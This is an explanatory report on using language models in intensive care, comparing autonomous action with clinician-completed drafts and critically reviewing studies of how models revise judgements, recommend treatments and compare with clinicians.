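# Language Models in Intensive Care: Autonomous Decisions or Drafts Completed by Experts

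## Intensive care decisions and the two ways of using a language model

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital unit for patients whose organs are failing or may fail. Staff monitor these patients continuously and change their treatment often. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. The term also covers systems that search patient records or place orders.

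A hospital can use a language model in an ICU in two ways. In autonomous use, the model's output affects a patient's care without a clinician approving it first. In assistive drafting, the model drafts a document, such as a handover note or a discharge summary, which has no effect until a clinician accepts it. Whether hospitals should limit models to drafting for now depends a good deal on how ICU decisions go wrong, how quickly they do, and who can notice.

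Researchers have studied both uses. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reviews 41 papers, published up to August 2025, on decision support, documentation, and education and communication with patients. Most of the studies were retrospective, and most of the models were from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o generation or earlier, which newer models have since replaced. Even so, ICU clinicians already use these models informally, according to *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026).

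### Six hours with one patient

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. According to figures cited by Shi and colleagues, it affects around 30% of patients during an ICU stay and accounts for about a fifth of deaths worldwide. Septic shock is its most dangerous form. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis*, updated in 2025, defines septic shock by two signs: blood pressure stays so low despite adequate fluids that the patient needs vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) to reach a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg, and blood lactate exceeds 2 mmol/L. In large groups of patients who met this definition, more than 40% died in hospital.

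In an invented case, a 58-year-old man who weighs 80 kg arrives in the ICU with pneumonia at one in the morning. He has already received a litre of fluid, and he has a mean arterial pressure of 52 and a lactate of 4.6. An arterial catheter measures his blood pressure with every heartbeat. Pumps log their rates, nurses chart his urine output each hour, and the laboratory returns blood gases, kidney function and blood counts. His records also include the emergency doctor's note, the nurses' remarks and a 2019 letter that mentions a penicillin allergy. A Canadian study cited in *User experience study to evaluate a clinical decision support system prototype* (2025) counted a median of 1,348 data points per critically ill patient per day. At an even rate, that would be about 340 between his arrival and seven o'clock, when the day team takes over.

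The night doctor must first decide on antibiotics. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose international panel writes the main treatment guidelines for sepsis, recommends giving them immediately, ideally within an hour of recognising the shock. A drug that this man is allergic to can harm him in minutes. A drug that doesn't work against the bacterium harms him over hours or days by leaving the infection untreated, and although the doctor can switch drugs at any time, switching cannot make up for the delay.

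Fluids come next. The panel suggests giving at least 30 mL per kg in the first three hours, which is 2.4 litres for him, and reassessing him often, because too little and too much fluid are both harmful. Surplus fluid collects in the lungs and tissues over hours. Staff can later remove it slowly with diuretics or a filtering machine.

His pressure stays low, so the doctor starts norepinephrine, the vasopressor that the panel recommends first, and aims for a mean pressure of about 65. This decision takes effect much faster. According to the label for Pfizer's *norepinephrine bitartrate injection, USP*, the effect on blood pressure becomes steady within 5 minutes of starting the infusion and stops within 1 to 2 minutes of ending it. A norepinephrine label published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, carries warnings that stopping the drug suddenly may cause marked hypotension and that leakage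 from the vein can kill the surrounding tissue. Even routine handling can disturb blood pressure. In *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* (2016), about 15% of pump changeovers moved the patient's mean pressure by more than a quarter. A nurse can correct a wrong rate in seconds, but if the heart or brain went short of blood in the meantime, the injury may be permanent.

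At four o'clock the man tires and the team puts him on a ventilator. He has acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs, for which the panel recommends small breaths of 6 mL per kg rather than breaths of more than 10 mL per kg. His height predicts a weight of about 70 kg, so each breath should be about 420 mL rather than more than 700 mL. A setting that is too large doesn't itself trigger an alarm, and it injures the lungs gradually. The team can correct the setting at once, but that doesn't immediately undo the injury.

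Discharge from the unit, days later, carries a risk even though it looks like the safest decision of all. The doctors stopped the patient's blood pressure tablets during the shock, and if the discharge summary leaves them out, nobody may restart them. Anyone who notices the omission can correct it with one line, but staff are no longer watching him every minute, so an error that causes harm slowly can last for weeks.

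Some of these guideline targets are better than others for judging a model. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high for small breaths, low for the initial fluid volume, and very low for antibiotics within the hour. Whether a model follows the fluid target is therefore only weak evidence of whether its decision was right.

The number of decisions also matters. Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues (2026), in *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, shadowed five physicians through 38 twelve-hour shifts in a German surgical ICU and recorded a median of 474 decisions per shift, or about one every 90 seconds. They scored each decision for risk to the patient, complexity, consequences, time pressure, strength of evidence and the physician's experience. By these scores, about 90% were small (such as stopping a stable medication), 10% were medium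 (such as taking a patient off the ventilator after a successful breathing trial), and only 8 of 17,953 were large (such as starting an external heart-lung machine in septic shock that resists other treatment). The team had not validated the scale, and five doctors in one unit cannot represent all ICUs. Still, software that required a doctor's approval for every small step would add interruptions to work that already has very few gaps.

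### What a language model does with the record

Software around the model first turns part of the record into text and places it in the prompt with an instruction, such as to summarise the night. The model then uses patterns from its training to calculate a probability for each possible next text fragment. The software picks one and adds it, and this repeats until the reply is complete. Devanand and colleagues stress that clinicians may receive a reply that sounds authoritative but is incomplete or wrong, because it comes from statistical association and no step checks the facts. The model can draw only on its training and on what it receives through the prompt or a search. If the nurse has seen mottled skin on the man's knees but not yet charted it, the summary will omit it.

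Some systems let the model issue commands, such as a search for the latest lactate result or a drug order, as well as write text. The software either carries out the command or holds it until a clinician signs it. The same model can therefore be a drafting tool in one hospital and autonomous in another, depending only on a software setting.

ICUs have long used simpler kinds of clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for making decisions. A fixed-rule alarm, for example, sounds when a measurement crosses a limit, such as when mean pressure falls below 60. Anyone who reads the rule can predict when the alarm will sound, but the alarm doesn't account for circumstances outside the rule. *Decision discovery using clinical decision support system decision log data* (2024) cites a figure of up to 1,000 alarms a day for a single health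 professional.

A risk score trained for one outcome combines many measurements into one estimate, such as the probability of sepsis in the coming hours. Researchers usually judge it by its AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who developed the condition above a randomly chosen one who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2026) reports AUROCs from about 0.80 to over 0.90 for early sepsis and for the risk of respiratory distress syndrome, with lower performance on patients from outside the development data.

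A language model has no single assigned outcome. It can take in the 2019 letter along with the blood gases, and Shi and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to select and prepare the input variables by hand. But no single number describes its errors. One handover note may contain forty statements, each of which can be correct, wrong or out of date, and it may omit something more important than any of them.

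### From summarising to acting alone

The table shows the same man's case, at about five in the morning, at each of five steps from assistance to autonomy. He needs increasing doses of norepinephrine, and at this point the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests adding vasopressin.

| Step | What the system does | What changes his care |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Condenses the night's notes and results, including the allergy and the rising dose | A doctor reads the summary and makes a decision |
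| Draft | Writes the handover note for seven o'clock | A doctor accepts the note, and the day team acts on it |
| Recommend | Displays advice to add vasopressin | A doctor agrees and enters the order |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces a higher norepinephrine rate that will start in two minutes | The time runs out with no objection |
| Act alone | Changes the pump rate and logs the change | The command itself; a doctor may step in afterwards |

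Published scales divide levels of autonomy differently. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels. At L0, a model gives general information, such as an explanation of norepinephrine for the man's family. At L1, it extracts and summarises information from his record, and at L2, it makes recommendations about him without changing the record. At L3, it plans a task, uses software tools and prepares orders or messages, which wait in a queue for a clinician's independent review. The scale has no level for a model that acts unless a clinician vetoes the action, or for one that acts alone, although Ye, Dineen and colleagues anticipate systems that carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps by themselves.

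Ye and colleagues rank a drafted order above a recommendation, whereas the table puts drafting below it. The two orderings are compatible because the risk of a draft depends largely on what it contains. A handover note mostly restates what has happened, but a completed order for vasopressin is itself a recommendation, and the doctor can place it with one click.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the CPT code set American physicians use to report their services, has a classification that extends to higher levels of autonomy. *CPT Appendix S*, as revised in May 2026, sorts medical software by its output and the role of that output in care. The highest class, "autonomous", has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician implements or rejects it. Level II software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before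 it begins. Level III software starts the action automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes. Only Levels II and III are autonomous use in the sense defined above, because Level I still requires a physician's approval, and silence during a veto period does not count as approval.

The veto also protects ICU patients less than it appears to. Norepinephrine acts within minutes, so a pause long enough for a doctor at another bed to notice the message may be longer than the patient can safely wait. If the pause is shorter, the doctor may not see the message in time.

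*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey published in July 2026, states that no current system fully achieves its top level, at which software runs a clinical workflow from start to finish with minimal oversight. That standard is demanding, and a system could fall well short of it and still change a pump rate without anyone's approval.

### Signing a draft and completing it

A clinician's acceptance of a draft can mean two different things. One is sign-off review, in which the clinician reads a finished draft and may approve it unchanged. This arrangement is familiar in hospitals. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (2025), an interview study of critical care, describes attending physicians who must sign off on decisions that residents suggest. The comparison is imperfect because a resident, unlike a language model, has usually examined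 the patient.

Mandatory expert completion means that a draft cannot be used until an expert has supplied or decided specified parts of it. Suppose the model writes the man's discharge summary. Under sign-off review, the doctor receives a complete text to approve, including the antibiotic's end date and a list of tablets. Under mandatory completion, the model fills in the history and results but leaves blank the end date and the decision about his blood pressure tablets, and the software will not release the summary until a doctor has entered both. A distracted doctor who does the minimum would send out the model's judgement under sign-off review, but would still have to make those two decisions under mandatory completion.

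The closest published counterpart is "assistive", the lowest class in the AMA scheme, in which the software supplies clinically relevant data without a conclusion and a physician must add the interpretation and the report. The match is partial because the class describes a division of labour for billing and does not require software to block an unfinished document. The boundary of the class is evidently hard to apply in practice, since AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* (2026) explains that physicians had needed more guidance on when they must interpret an output themselves and when it could stand on its own.

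Completion safeguards only the parts of the summary that someone thought to leave blank. Doctors still check the rest by ordinary reading, which is prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. A hurried doctor can also fill in a blank badly.

### Readiness belongs to the whole arrangement

Whether a language model is ready for intensive care depends on what it will be used for and how much autonomy it will have. Ye and colleagues treat evaluation as a way of showing that a system is sufficient for a defined purpose and scope at a given level of autonomy. Devanand and colleagues sort ICU uses into three tiers of risk and observe that identical outputs may be appropriate in one setting and unacceptable in another. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026), which covers the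 neighbouring field of research management, separates how independently a system acts from how much its action matters, because two equally independent tools can differ greatly in impact.

Readiness therefore depends on the combination of model, task, setting and form of oversight. The sentence "increase norepinephrine from 8 to 10 micrograms a minute" is harmless in a teaching exercise, a suggestion in a note that a consultant reads at the bedside, and treatment when sent as a command to a pump. The risk from the same model can also change with the setting, for example if a unit has one resident for twelve beds at night or a record that runs half an hour behind the monitors. A new version of the model is a new combination too, so results for the old version do not automatically apply to it.

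Oversight includes deciding the cases that a system hands back. Ye and colleagues would rather have a system that handles 20% of tasks with 99% accuracy and defers the rest than one that handles 80% of tasks with 80% accuracy. As an illustration, in a median shift of 474 decisions in the German unit, the first system would make about 95 decisions and get one wrong, while the second would make about 379 and get 76 wrong. But the first system would also leave the doctor with 379 decisions to make, so it would save much less work. Whether one error per shift is tolerable depends on how serious it is, and the accuracy percentage counts a forgotten tablet the same as a stopped norepinephrine pump.

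## How well models revise their judgement as an ICU patient changes

The right advice for an ICU patient can change within hours. For example, a man with septic shock needs fluid at two in the morning, but by four his lungs are failing and more fluid could make his breathing worse. A useful model would have to detect the change and drop its earlier advice. Exam-style questions cannot measure this because they present all the facts at once and require a single answer.

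Two experiments from 2026 used real records to measure how well models revise their judgement as an ICU patient changes. Both used MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so neither can show how well models would do with another hospital's patients and charting habits.

### Marking advice with hindsight

In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a test from 94 ICU stays, each from a different patient, balanced by outcome and by whether the stay was shorter or longer than 96 hours. They divided each stay into half-hour windows because staff took a new action every 22 minutes on average. They sampled about ten windows per stay, mostly from busy periods, and senior ICU physicians labelled 930 of them.

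The physicians judged each window knowing how the whole stay had turned out. The staff had worked with incomplete information and were sometimes wrong, so scoring a model on whether it agreed with them would have rewarded it for copying their mistakes and penalised it for avoiding them. At least two of the five physicians labelled each window independently, and the team dropped windows on which they disagreed. They considered nearly three quarters of the 2,196 recorded actions (72.45%) to be best practice and another 22.36% acceptable, but thought that the remaining 5.19% could have harmed the patient. The potentially harmful actions, about 114 in total, occurred in 93 of the 930 windows. Some of them may have looked right at the time, so these figures don't measure carelessness.

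The model receives only the record up to the window in question. It classifies the patient as improving, stable or deteriorating, lists up to five acute problems, and recommends up to five actions for the next hour. The fourth task concerns red flags, which are actions that a reasonable clinician might consider but that would endanger this patient. The physicians listed these separately, and the team checked the model's recommendations against them.

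Hindsight improves the answer key, but the key still depends partly on what the staff did. The correct actions are the recorded ones that the physicians rated as best practice or acceptable, plus any that they wrote in. A sound alternative is marked wrong if the staff didn't use it and the physicians didn't write it in. In one published example, the correct actions for a stable patient are drinking water and being weighed daily, which a model could reasonably leave out of its recommendations.

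### What structured memory changed

Shen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3-235B, and varied how each received the record. One version supplied everything charted so far, another only the current half hour. A retrieval version searched the record and supplied five relevant windows. The fourth, which the team designed and named ICU-Evo, keeps a structured memory with five parts:

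- recent measurements at full detail
- trends in vital signs and laboratory values
- a permanent log of critical events
- a running summary of the stay
- "insights", which are hypotheses about how this patient differs from a typical one

ICU-Evo updates the measurements and trends every half hour. Every six hours, the language model rewrites the summary, adds critical events and revises the insights. The same model then answers from this memory.

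To measure safety, the team defined a harmful recommendation rate (HRR). For each stay, it divides the number of recommendations that match a red flag by the number of recommendations made, and then averages the result over all stays:

HRR = (1 ÷ number of stays) × the sum, over all stays, of (flagged recommendations ÷ all recommendations)

Short and long stays count equally in the HRR. If 2 of a model's 10 recommendations in a short stay matched a red flag, and 10 of its 100 recommendations in a long stay did, the rates would be 20% and 10%, and the HRR would be their average, 15%.

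The table compares retrieval with structured memory. The last column comes from a larger set of 11,862 windows, which Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled with access to data from the whole stay.

| Model and input | Patient status correct | Recommended actions recovered | HRR, physicians' labels | HRR, Gemini's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, retrieval | 40.2% | 31.3% | 21.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ICU-Evo | 45.9% | 53.4% | 30.0% | 8.7% |
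| GPT-5.4, retrieval | 28.8% | 39.8% | 23.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.4, ICU-Evo | 31.2% | 53.4% | 47.3% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, retrieval | 31.5% | 32.4% | 9.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, ICU-Evo | 25.3% | 35.7% | 11.7% | 29.2% |

Structured memory helped models recognise problems. With ICU-Evo, at least one of the five problems that GPT-5.4 listed matched the physicians' list in 86.7% of windows, compared with 59.9% with retrieval. Giving models the whole record did not help in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 15.2% of the recommended actions with the whole record, fewer than when it had only the current half hour.

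Patient status was the weakest task. The physicians labelled 63.0% of windows as stable, so a program that always answered "stable" would have been more accurate than every system in the table. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because models were also allowed to answer that the data were insufficient, which was not among the physicians' labels. Macro-F1 is fairer because it gives equal weight to improving, stable and deteriorating patients. Always answering "stable" would score about 0.26 on this measure, while GPT-5.4 with ICU-Evo scored 0.264 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ICU-Evo scored 0.365.

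### The 47.3% figure

Shen and colleagues conclude that better recall comes with lower safety. Their main evidence is that GPT-5.4 with ICU-Evo recovered 53.4% of the recommended actions, but 47.3% of its own recommendations matched a red flag. If a patient got five recommendations every two hours, about 28 of the 60 made each day would be flagged.

The 47.3% figure does not fit the rest of the paper. Shen and colleagues report the HRR of GPT-5.4 with ICU-Evo by disease group, and it is between 10.4% and 18.2% in the five largest groups, which make up 82% of the stays. Even if every recommendation in the remaining 18% had matched a red flag, the average over all stays would be only about 30%. Shen and colleagues also sorted 394 flagged recommendations by type. If these are all the flagged ones and the system made five recommendations in each of the 930 windows, 8.5% of its recommendations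 were flagged, close to the 9.0% in the larger set. Their project page describes 47.3% as an increase in unsafe recommendations, which is a different quantity from the HRR.

Gemini's results with ICU-Evo have the same problem. Its 30.0% and its 53.4% for recovered actions are both higher than its results for the disease groups allow. The 53.4% is also identical to GPT-5.4's.

A more defensible estimate of the flagged share for GPT-5.4 with ICU-Evo is 9% to 14%, where the upper value is the average of the five disease groups weighted by their size. That is five to nine flagged recommendations per patient per day instead of 28. The trade-off between recovering more actions and having more recommendations flagged is also smaller. In the same disease groups, switching from retrieval to ICU-Evo raised the share of recovered actions from about 40% to 54%, and the flagged share only from about 13%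 to 14%. In the larger set, the flagged share fell slightly. Qwen3-235B had a higher flagged share with ICU-Evo in both sets, but it recovered only slightly more actions in one and no more in the other.

If the flags are right, five a day would still be far too many for a system that acted alone. Of the 394 flagged recommendations, 135 concerned blood pressure and vasopressors, 64 fluids and diuretics, 54 blood thinners, and 53 ventilation and sedation. These are the treatments that can harm an ICU patient fastest. Shen and colleagues found that models tend to recognise part of a syndrome and recommend the full set of treatments for it before ruling out reasons to withhold some.

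One of their cases is a 55-year-old woman on her eighth day in the ICU after a severe brain haemorrhage. The pressure in her skull kept rising, and ICU-Evo had stored an insight that she would need early, aggressive treatment with drugs such as mannitol, which draw water out of the brain. By then her blood sodium had reached 155 mmol/L, and her blood was so concentrated that the physicians considered further routine doses dangerous. The system recommended the drugs anyway. Its trend memory held no sodium values for that period, so it contained no evidence against the stored insight.

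Another case shows a weakness in the scoring. The patient had a long-standing heart defect and a normal oxygen saturation of only 85% to 93%. The physicians marked raising the oxygen supply to push saturation above 95% as a red flag. ICU-Evo recommended continuing oxygen with a target of 88% to 92% and avoiding too much, and the scoring software counted this as a match with the red flag. The recommendation did depart from the physicians' advice, which was to give oxygen only if saturation fell below 85% or symptoms appeared, but it was not the action they had flagged and included a warning against it.

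The software makes such errors because it compares texts by similarity of meaning, and two sentences on the same subject can be similar even when they recommend opposite things. In a check on 100 pairs of actions labelled by an intensive care specialist, it classified 96 correctly and made no false matches. The sample was small, though, and half of the pairs were deliberately chosen to be true matches.

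The larger set has a further weakness, since a language model, Gemini, wrote its labels. Gemini's labels agreed well with the physicians' on the 930 windows, with F1 scores of at least 0.895 out of 1. Shen and colleagues infer from this that models have enough medical knowledge but fail to combine evidence as it arrives. The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because Gemini had access to what happened next when it wrote the labels. Some of the gap must arise because the future is hard for anyone to predict.

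Determining how large that part is would require a physician's score on the same task, but no physician worked through the windows with only the earlier record and wrote five recommendations for the same software to mark. The 5.19% of recorded actions rated potentially harmful can't replace that score, because physicians rated those actions directly, whereas software matched the models' recommendations to a separate list. The team also ran each configuration only once, so small differences between systems may be due to chance.

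### Changing only the earlier judgement

Shen and colleagues also report anchoring, meaning that a model keeps its early interpretation of a patient despite later evidence. As numerical support, they report that Qwen3-235B recommended at least one correct action in 52.6% of windows with the stored insights and 60.1% without them. But removing the log of critical events also raised the result, to 59.5%, as did removing the trends or the summary. The insights may have misled the model, or it may have done better with less to read.

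Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes only the earlier judgement and keeps the patient's data the same. Zeng and Zhang (2026) ran one in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. They selected 1,000 patients who went on a ventilator between 12 and 72 hours after entering the ICU, and matched each with a patient of the same sex, similar age and same unit who did not. At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, a model estimated the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours. They used only time points before ventilation began, which left 6,580 estimates.

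The model made each estimate after the first in two ways, once from the patient's data alone and once from the data plus its own previous assessment, with an instruction to keep or revise it. The previous assessment included the earlier probability and the evidence the model had listed for and against. The data already covered the preceding 24 hours, which at these time points was the whole ICU stay so far, so the previous assessment added almost no information about the patient.

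It nevertheless moved the estimates of the main model, Qwen3-8B, by 14.9 percentage points on average. The error grew in 46.2% of cases, shrank in 30.3% and stayed the same in the rest. In a separate set of 2,000 patients, where the task was to predict the start of vasopressors, the error grew in 46.7% of cases and shrank in 28.8%.

Part of this harm may come from the model giving higher estimates overall. When it was given its earlier assessment, it estimated the risk of ventilation 9.5 points higher on average. At least half of the estimates were for patients who did not need a ventilator in the next 24 hours, and any increase makes those estimates less accurate. So this comparison alone doesn't show that the model stuck too closely to its earlier assessment.

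In the controlled test, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data identical, left the written part of the earlier assessment blank and changed only its probability, to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Moving it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points for ventilation (95% confidence interval 25.7 to 26.6) and by 24.5 points for vasopressors. When the supplied probability was in the wrong direction, for example 90% for a patient who did not need a ventilator, the average error was 58.8 points, compared with 32.6 when it was in the right direction.

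For the man with septic shock, two copies of the same record at three in the morning could produce risk estimates of, say, 40% and 66%, solely because of a number the software had carried over. A doctor who saw only one estimate couldn't tell whether that number had affected it.

### Slower to register recovery

Zeng and Zhang also did the reverse, keeping the earlier judgement fixed and altering the new evidence. They made the patient's breathing look worse or better in three steps. The largest step changed the breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and the oxygen supply by 4 litres a minute.

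Qwen3-8B did respond to the evidence, although the word "anchoring" suggests a model stuck on its first answer. Worse measurements raised its estimate in at least 97% of cases, better ones lowered it in at least 87%, and larger changes nearly always had larger effects. When the new text only repeated old measurements, the estimate hardly changed.

However, the largest worsening raised the model's estimate by 45.2 points, while the largest improvement lowered it by only 25.6. Some of that difference arises because an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this by dividing each change in the estimate by the largest change possible in that direction, so that a rise from 30% to 65% and a fall from 30% to 15% both count as one half. On this scale, the model responded slightly more to improvement when the change in the patient's condition was smallest,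 but still responded more to worsening, by 0.158, when it was largest.

Equal responses to improvement and deterioration may not be the right standard. A fall in oxygen saturation from 95% to 88% is alarming, whereas a rise from 92% to 99% is only mildly reassuring, so a good clinician would also react more to the fall. Because saturation cannot exceed 100%, some improvements must have been smaller than the matching deteriorations. The result is best read as a reason to test models on recovering patients. Staff have to decide when to lower norepinephrine, reduce sedation and remove the breathing tube, and a risk estimate that falls too slowly would favour keeping patients on treatments that have harms of their own.

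Missing a deterioration is usually worse than reacting to a false alarm, but a hospital can allow for this when it sets the threshold at which staff act. If the imbalance also inflates the probability itself, caution is applied twice, and nobody can see how much has been added.

### Instructions failed, and a filter kept little

Zeng and Zhang tried two instructions to stop a model leaning too heavily on its earlier assessment. One told the model to assess the current data before looking at the earlier assessment. This reduced the pull towards it by 1.4 points but did not make the estimates more accurate. The other warned that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date, which does not help a model work out when that assessment is right. The warning reduced the pull by a similar amount but increased by 4 points the share of estimates that the earlier assessment made worse.

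They then tried a rule outside the model, called Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update. It compares seven breathing measurements, such as oxygen saturation and blood acidity, with their values at the previous time point. Each measurement that has changed enough counts as a vote for improvement or deterioration. The software uses the estimate influenced by the earlier assessment only if the votes favor the direction of that influence by at least two. Otherwise it uses the estimate made from the data alone.

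Among the estimates that the earlier assessment changed for better or worse, the rule reduced the share made worse from 60.4% to 46.9%. Keeping the same number of revisions at random left it at about 60%, so the votes did help identify which revisions to keep. But the rule kept the influenced estimate in only 5.6% of cases, and average accuracy on this task was still no better than with the simpler approach of giving the model the data without its earlier assessment. That approach would be harder over a stay of several weeks, because the whole record no longer fits comfortably into a prompt and has to be summarised.

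### Larger and newer models

Zeng and Zhang compared estimates with and without the earlier assessment on eight open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, a rough measure of model size. Including the earlier assessment raised the average error in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Size made no consistent difference. The error rose less in larger versions of Qwen and Mistral than in smaller ones, but slightly more in the larger version of MedGemma, a model adapted to medicine. Zeng and Zhang ran the controlled tests and tried the remedies only on Qwen3-8B.

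Qwen3-8B also performed barely above chance (0.5), with an AUROC of 0.545 without the earlier assessment and 0.541 with it. A model that gets so little from the patient's data could easily be swayed by any number in the prompt, and a more capable model might give the data more weight. This is the study's most serious limitation, and no one appears to have published a replication on newer models as of early October 2026.

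Somewhat larger open models also do badly when ICU evidence conflicts. *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 moments from MIMIC-IV when patients were calm and reported no pain, but their mean arterial pressure had been below 65 for more than five minutes in the past hour. The models had to predict whether organ function would worsen markedly within 12 hours, as it did in half the cases. GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion parameters, identified only 19.8% of the deteriorations. LLaDA2.1-Flash identified 93.9%, but it also wrongly predicted deterioration in 93% of the patients who did not deteriorate. Overall, both models were right about half the time, about as often as guessing would be.

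Liu and colleagues then built a system that assigns the patient to a risk category, fetches more data and reconsiders the category. It reached 54.6%, compared with 54.1% without the reconsideration step, so explicit revision added very little. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the two outcomes may be hard to distinguish with the available data, whatever the method.

The evidence on newer commercial models comes from diagnosis outside the ICU. *CLIMB* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 in simulated consultations with patients who had two equally severe conditions. The model was about twice as likely to identify the condition whose findings came first, although it had been instructed not to stop at one diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixing on Kaposi sarcoma, a skin and tissue cancer, and missing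 a more likely relapse of lymphoma. The paper's examples were selected, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) found some evidence to the contrary. It revealed 1,035 cases to 11 models piece by piece. The models answered too early, giving more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. But when they changed an answer, they corrected a wrong one up to 10.6 times as often as they replaced a right one with a wrong one. Newer models may therefore revise well when they revise at all. None of these tests changed the model's earlier judgement while holding the patient's data fixed, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.6 would shift by 26 points or by two.

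### What repeated use adds to a single error

A model that answers a single question wrongly does limited damage. An ICU system would answer every hour or two for days, which gives it more chances to be wrong. If five recommendations per patient were flagged each day, a unit with twelve patients would have to catch about 60 a day.

Repetition could also protect patients, because a later answer can correct an earlier one. If a model were wrong one time in ten and its errors were independent, it would be wrong twice in a row one time in a hundred. Once its earlier answer becomes part of its input, the errors are no longer independent, and the chance of two wrong answers in a row lies somewhere between one in a hundred and one in ten. A doctor who sees the same assessment at two, four and six o'clock may therefore treat it as three independent assessments, when the evidence is closer to that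 of a single one.

Zeng and Zhang found that about a third of the difference in the supplied number passed into the next estimate. If the same fraction carried over each time and nothing else sustained the influence, a gap of 80 points would shrink to 26, then to about 9, then to 3. With six hours between estimates, as in their study, this would take most of a day, whereas norepinephrine acts within minutes.

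In real use, the system's own treatment could also sustain a mistaken judgement. If a system acting alone overestimates the man's shock, it may give him more norepinephrine than he needs. The next record would then show an acceptable blood pressure on a high dose, which looks like severe shock under control and seems to confirm the mistake. Neither experiment could detect this effect, because both used stored records in which the model's advice never reached the patient.

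The same loop occurs more slowly in drafting. If a handover note wrongly states that the man responds well to fluid and a doctor accepts it, the statement enters his record under the doctor's name. The next draft draws on that record, so the model receives its own error as a clinician's finding. A doctor can break the loop by correcting the sentence, which is never possible with the pump, but someone has to notice the sentence among forty others.

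## Models compared with clinicians, from stored records to patient trials

RealICU did not compare the models with physicians doing the same task, but other researchers have made such comparisons. Most used examination questions or stored records, and a few ran randomised trials. Hospitals can learn more from studies that are closer to real care, but there are fewer of them.

### Examination questions

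In October 2024, Workum, Volkers and colleagues gave five language models 1,181 multiple-choice questions at the level of the European Diploma in Intensive Care (*Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models*, 2025). GPT-4o answered 93.3% correctly. On a separate 77-question practice exam, it scored 89.0%, while the 350 physicians who had taken the same exam averaged 61.9%. Most of these physicians were still preparing for the diploma, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o outperforms experienced intensivists.

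Newer models have since replaced all five, but the results suggest that asking any model the same question again is a poor way to catch its errors. Workum and colleagues asked each model 100 of the questions ten times each. Mistral Large gave the same answer at least eight times out of ten on every question, and 19% of those consistent answers were wrong.

A high score on multiple-choice questions shows that a model has the knowledge to answer them, but an ICU record doesn't come with a list of options that includes the right answer.

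### ICU diagnoses and discharges

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, instead used the records of 184 real patients who had stayed in an emergency ICU in Shenzhen between April 2025 and March 2026. They removed the stated diagnoses, asked four models for the most probable one, and compared the answers with the consensus of three senior intensivists. The models received the record of the whole stay, including pathology findings and genetic tests for microbes, but even the best of them, Qiyuan 3.0.1, which Mindray built for critical care, put the right diagnosis first in only 64.1% of cases. GPT-5.1 reached 59.2%, DeepSeek V3.1 57.1% and Qwen3-32B 51.6%. The gap between Qiyuan and GPT-5.1 was small enough to be due to chance, although it had been 18 points in the team's pilot of 30 cases.

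These figures probably understate how well the models did, because many ICU patients have several correct diagnoses. The man with septic shock also has pneumonia and acute respiratory distress syndrome, and a model could be marked wrong for listing them in a different order from the intensivists. Each model's first three answers contained a median of two correct diagnoses.

A bigger problem is that no doctor worked through the same cases without knowing the answer, so we don't know whether 64% is below a doctor's level. Zheng and colleagues cite a diagnostic error rate of up to 23% in ICUs, but that figure comes from other research and doesn't mean doctors would score 77% on this test.

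*Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with the doctors treating the patients, who never saw the models' answers. The researchers wrote standard summaries of 398 patients in a Turkish ICU and asked each model whether each patient could leave the unit. A customised ChatGPT based on GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' decision in 87.2% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 66.3%. ChatGPT had instructions from discharge guidelines built in, while Gemini ran in its ordinary web version, so the gap may come from the set-up as much as from the models.

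The 87.2% agreement is less impressive because most of the decisions were easy. The doctors discharged 241 patients, none of whom was on a ventilator, and kept 157, 96 of whom were on one. Discharging everyone who wasn't on a ventilator would have matched the doctors' decisions in 337 of the 398 cases, or 84.7%. For patients who died in the unit, the team used data from the day before death, when presumably few of them looked ready to leave.

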